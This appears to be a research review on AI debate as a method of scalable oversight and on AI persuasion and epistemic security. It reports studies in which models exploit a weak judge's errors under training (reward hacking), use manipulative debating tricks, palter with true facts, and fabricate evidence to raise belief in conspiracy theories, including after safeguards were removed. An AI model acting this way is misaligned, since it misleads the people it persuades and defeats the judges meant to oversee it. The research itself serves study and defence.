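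Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on more kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy, but whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. It helped little or not at all when the judge could already see everything relevant, which again suggests that much of debate's benefit came from access to evidence. Kenton and colleagues also warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because the lone advocate argues for the wrong answer half the time.

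### A measure of the advantage

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that judges' accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a judge believes whatever an AI system says. Current models usually give the right answer when they can choose, so this judge would usually be right, although a lie would have worked just as well. They propose the agent score difference instead:

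agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a system has argued for that. The two need not add up to one, because they come from different conversations. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the credulous judge both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

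This is close to the truth advantage defined earlier, but it uses logarithms, so it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities rather than the gap. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.69, more than twice the score for 0.8 and 0.6, although the gap is half as wide.

In a small trial with 100 grade-school math problems, debate scored higher than every other method, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge decide alone. Some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not, so part of the advantage may have come from better information. The trial also relied on models that were instructed to lie, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such models may poorly imitate a system that deceives for its own ends.

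### Judges who can see everything

An experiment tests argument more directly if the judge has the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the second model raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

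Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the advantage came mostly from a capable critic's tendency to favor the truth and from a judge able to verify what it said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

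In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) staged debates on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change before human judges with differing prior beliefs, and concluded that debate helped the judges assess the claims. AI models generally lean toward the scientific consensus on such subjects, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the strength of the true case and how much from the debaters' readiness to make it.

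Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without a hidden text to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but was about 50% after hearing a single advocate. Since neither debater had been given privileged evidence, the gain must have come from their arguments, their knowledge, or their leaning toward truth. The gain is also modest, because the judges started below chance and would have reached 50% just by becoming unsure of their answers.

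Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Pooling judgments helped people more than models. With votes weighted by confidence, groups of people improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly outperform panels of three, as one would expect if the copies make the same errors.

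### The debaters' own leaning

Most of these experiments required a model to defend a falsehood, which a model trained to be truthful may do badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead recorded models' opinions on subjective questions and then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when arguing for what they already believed, although their arguments against their own beliefs scored higher for clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no correct answers, the advantage came from the models' beliefs rather than from truth. The same advantage would favor falsehood if a model sincerely held a false belief.

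The same doubt applies to a small experiment in which limited fact-checking made judges worse at picking the honest debater. Two copies of a Llama model debated questions about three fictional worlds. The judge had not read the descriptions of these worlds but could ask a few yes-or-no questions of a model that had. When the judge could ask no questions, the dishonest debater won only 1.9% of the time. Since the judge could not check any claims, either the true case was easier to argue or the model was bad at arguing for the false one.

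When the judge could ask two questions, the dishonest debater won 9.4% of the time. Sometimes the judge asked about a nearly right statement, and a flat "no" discredited the honest side. At other times, the judge confirmed the dishonest debater's true but irrelevant statement and then accepted the rest of that debater's case. In a smaller run with twenty questions, the dishonest debater never won.

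### Tricks that help either side

An honest debater may have an advantage and still lose to a better performer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side padded its case, used jargon or fallacies, or tried to lock in the judge's first impression. The researchers gave these tricks to the right side and the wrong side equally often, and verdicts shifted by 8.6 points toward whichever side used them. The tricks worked as symmetric weapons even though each debater had an opponent.

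The honest side had little advantage to offset this. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% on average. This was a hard test, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had found most suspicious, and the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. The result is still far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues got from human judges who also hadn't read the story. Khan's judges had been trained and selected, and they could rely on verified quotations, while Liu's had only the debaters' accounts of the facts. Among Liu's judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

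A correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many accurate arguments may be good enough to win, so a debater can choose and frame them to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their mathematical model, small biases in the debater's reports don't change the outcome of the debate, but the information these biases convey can add up over many rounds. This is close to paltering, except that the debater is right about the question under debate.

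Training could make such tricks more common, since it rewards whatever sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only presented solutions, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's errors. Also training it as a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model that learned from the correct answers. The judge saw the whole problem in every case, so the advantage came from the critic's arguments.

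It also depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw.

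## AI persuasion and epistemic security, 2024 to 2026

People who use a chatbot usually hear only one advocate, without the opponent who would object in an AI debate. Often nobody tells them afterward whether they were right to believe the chatbot. These conversations matter for epistemic security, the protection of a society's ability to form well-founded beliefs and act on them.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden set a goal of "asymmetric persuasion" for such systems, meaning that AI should be much better at persuading people of true claims than of arbitrary ones. In Alexander's terms, AI should be an asymmetric weapon that favors truth. Finnveden took some encouragement from an early test in which models seemed better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. But he noted that developers can more easily measure whether a model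 has changed someone's mind than whether the new belief is true. Training on the easier measure would make models better at persuading people of both true and false claims.

Like Alexander, Finnveden expected people who think they are right to support a fair method, but he thought timing matters. They may invest in the method before they know its conclusions, but oppose it if they first learn that it contradicts them. For example, two parties might both fund an AI system to forecast the effects of a tax cut, but only before it publishes a forecast.

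### A chatbot with one conclusion

In October 2025 Mikhail Samin announced a chatbot that argues AI is likely to kill everyone. In the title of his post, *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, "x-risk" means existential risk and "pilling" means winning converts. Samin wrote on LessWrong that he had tried hard to make the chatbot use only correct and valid arguments. When a reader asked him to publish its instructions, he refused because someone could use them for "low-integrity stuff".

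Critics took this as an admission that the tool was symmetric. A defender replied that Alexander had been writing about rhetorical techniques, and that the chatbot might use only techniques that favor truth, even if someone could easily adapt its code to use others. The defender added that a tool is symmetric if it is just as useful to the side that is wrong. If it were enough that this side could use it, almost every useful tool would count as symmetric.

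The defender is right about the definition, but Samin's good intentions don't show that the chatbot meets it. Another commenter asked whether language models would do any better at convincing people that AI is not a big risk. That is the right question, because showing a truth advantage requires measuring persuasion in both directions, and Samin had measured only one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

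*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 3,996 Americans across four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the true position.

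Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference of about 1.5 points was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

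One difference does not show up in the averages. In Study 1, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But part of the gap may come from the scale. The average participant started at about 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

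Truth had a larger advantage when participants considered what they would say in public. In Study 4, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments in favor had much less effect. The largest increase in supportive posts with any of the four models was 8.8 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

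This asymmetry appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about spreading a claim that could be false because doing so can damage their reputation. If the same holds for real posts, false beliefs that AI creates would spread less than the corrections.

### What the listener already knows

Many people ask AI about things less contentious than conspiracies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions with definite answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI advisor, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the final conversation,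 the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

In the first two experiments, this last conversation was about a question on which the participant felt especially unsure, and truth had no detectable advantage. In Experiment 1, the advisor won people over 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. In Experiment 4, which used answers that people had given confidently, the advisor succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that again narrowly missed significance. Truth had a clearer advantage with human persuaders, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

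When Jones and colleagues pooled the suitable AI conversations from all four experiments, the advisor succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. They estimated that this gap grew with the listener's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Most of the increase came from people who were originally right. The advisor's estimated success in talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose from 50% to 90%. Confident people who were wrong were nearly as easy to correct as less confident ones.

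So the advantage came largely from what listeners already knew. This limits the advantage's value, because people tend to consult AI when they are unsure. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

One result supports Alexander's faith in discussion. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message stating the advisor's answer, without any argument. Among people who never learned the correct answers, these messages changed minds 25% of the time when the answer was true and 32% when it was false. Conversations succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. Discussion apparently gave people a chance to notice flaws in the case for a false answer. But the AI may have argued better for answers it would have given anyway, a problem that also affects experiments on AI debate.

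### Persuasion by volume

Alexander expected truth to win careful discussions because more facts support a true claim than a false one. But an AI system can invent facts to support a false claim, and facts, or statements that sound like facts, are what make AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Of eight strategies, telling a model to present facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's morals. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

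The claims also became less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. When told to use other strategies, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some open models generate at least 12 replies at each turn, then used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This moved opinions by another 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

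These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the conversations, inaccurate claims gave no detectable advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but did not measurably change their persuasiveness.

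Volume is nevertheless a symmetric weapon, because it helps whoever can produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others. AI was more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A campaign with AI could therefore beat one without it, regardless of which was right.

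An honest advocate also needs facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect weakened sharply when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Framing the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken it.

Influence in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life, since the participants in these studies had agreed to talk with an AI system, often for pay. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. Still, in the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

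### Requiring models to tell the truth

One safeguard against AI that persuades with factual claims is to stop it from making false ones. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for it, but still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against it. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew from about one point in Study 2 to more than six. The researchers call this result exploratory because they did not preregister the study separately.

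The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the total decline, and the model's failure to argue its side accounts for the rest. The instruction weakened the false side more because fewer true facts support it.

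GPT-4o could still raise belief in false theories by paltering, that is, by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or combining true statements to imply something false. For example, an AI system could accurately describe experiments that a government once hid and let the listener conclude that it must be hiding this one too. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find little to correct in such an argument. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the Study 3 conversations.

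Study 4 tested whether newer models had safeguards of their own. The researchers gave four of them permission to invent evidence and recorded what happened when they were supposed to promote a theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Average change in belief | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
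| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 explicitly refused in 15.6% of the conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but the results for the other three suggest that developers cannot count on this by default. Among those three, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most, which is further evidence that AI's persuasiveness does not come from lying.

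Truthfulness constraints have two weaknesses. They bind only people who use a model that has them, and the GPT-4o in Study 1 shows that someone with the right skills can remove a model's safeguards. They also favor whatever the model treats as true, even when it is false. The tobacco industry conspired to create doubt that smoking causes cancer, but a model trained mainly on the industry's public statements might have denied the conspiracy while following its truthfulness constraints.

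### Correction and feedback

Correction can help after a model has misled someone. After each conversation promoting a theory, Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI might have lied, then had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the earlier false claims. In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it was before the experiment. In Study 2, one participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after the AI promoted the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

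In Study 4, people who had heard the case against a theory also received the correction, and they kept their new doubts. The correction therefore reversed the effect of false arguments but not of true ones, as an asymmetric weapon should. But it came immediately, from a system that had access to the whole conversation. Outside an experiment, corrections seldom reach the people who need them, as Nyhan found with fact-checks.

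Feedback on a system's record helps people decide how much to trust it next time. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, an advisor that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of people, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. People in that experiment often resisted the advisor's false claims when they felt sure of their own answer, but they didn't trust it any less afterward.

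Even with feedback, most people followed an advisor that had been wrong every time. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. In many matters, such as career advice or disputed history, reliable feedback comes late or never.

A warning before the conversation is easier to provide. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. But a warning that weakens honest and dishonest advocates equally does not favor truth. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its case against conspiracy theories. A study that gave the same warning before true and false arguments could show whether the warning is an asymmetric safeguard.

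### Independent evaluation and other proposals

Other safeguards are only proposals. Finnveden wants independent organizations to publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. They would count true, debatable and false statements, and check whether a system gives contradictory answers to different audiences. They would also look for questions on which it becomes evasive or changes its sources for political or commercial reasons.

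His most useful suggestion for detecting paltering is to test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. A system that palters would fail this test even if it passed a fact-check. Researchers can already measure this. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, participants were right about the final question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it. No one has yet tested whether regular public reports would change how developers build their models or how much people trust them.

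*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes public logs of significant changes to models and a way to retract outputs that prove false. It also recommends teaching people to question AI outputs and designing interfaces that show how certain a piece of information is. Such education may help, since Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. But this resistance favors truth only if the claims people resist are mainly false.

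Finnveden also suggests laws against companies paying to have an AI system favor them, or against a system telling different audiences contradictory things. He is more wary of a law against blatant falsehoods. It might do good if courts applied it only to clear cases, but a government that could decide what counts as false could also use the law against its opponents.
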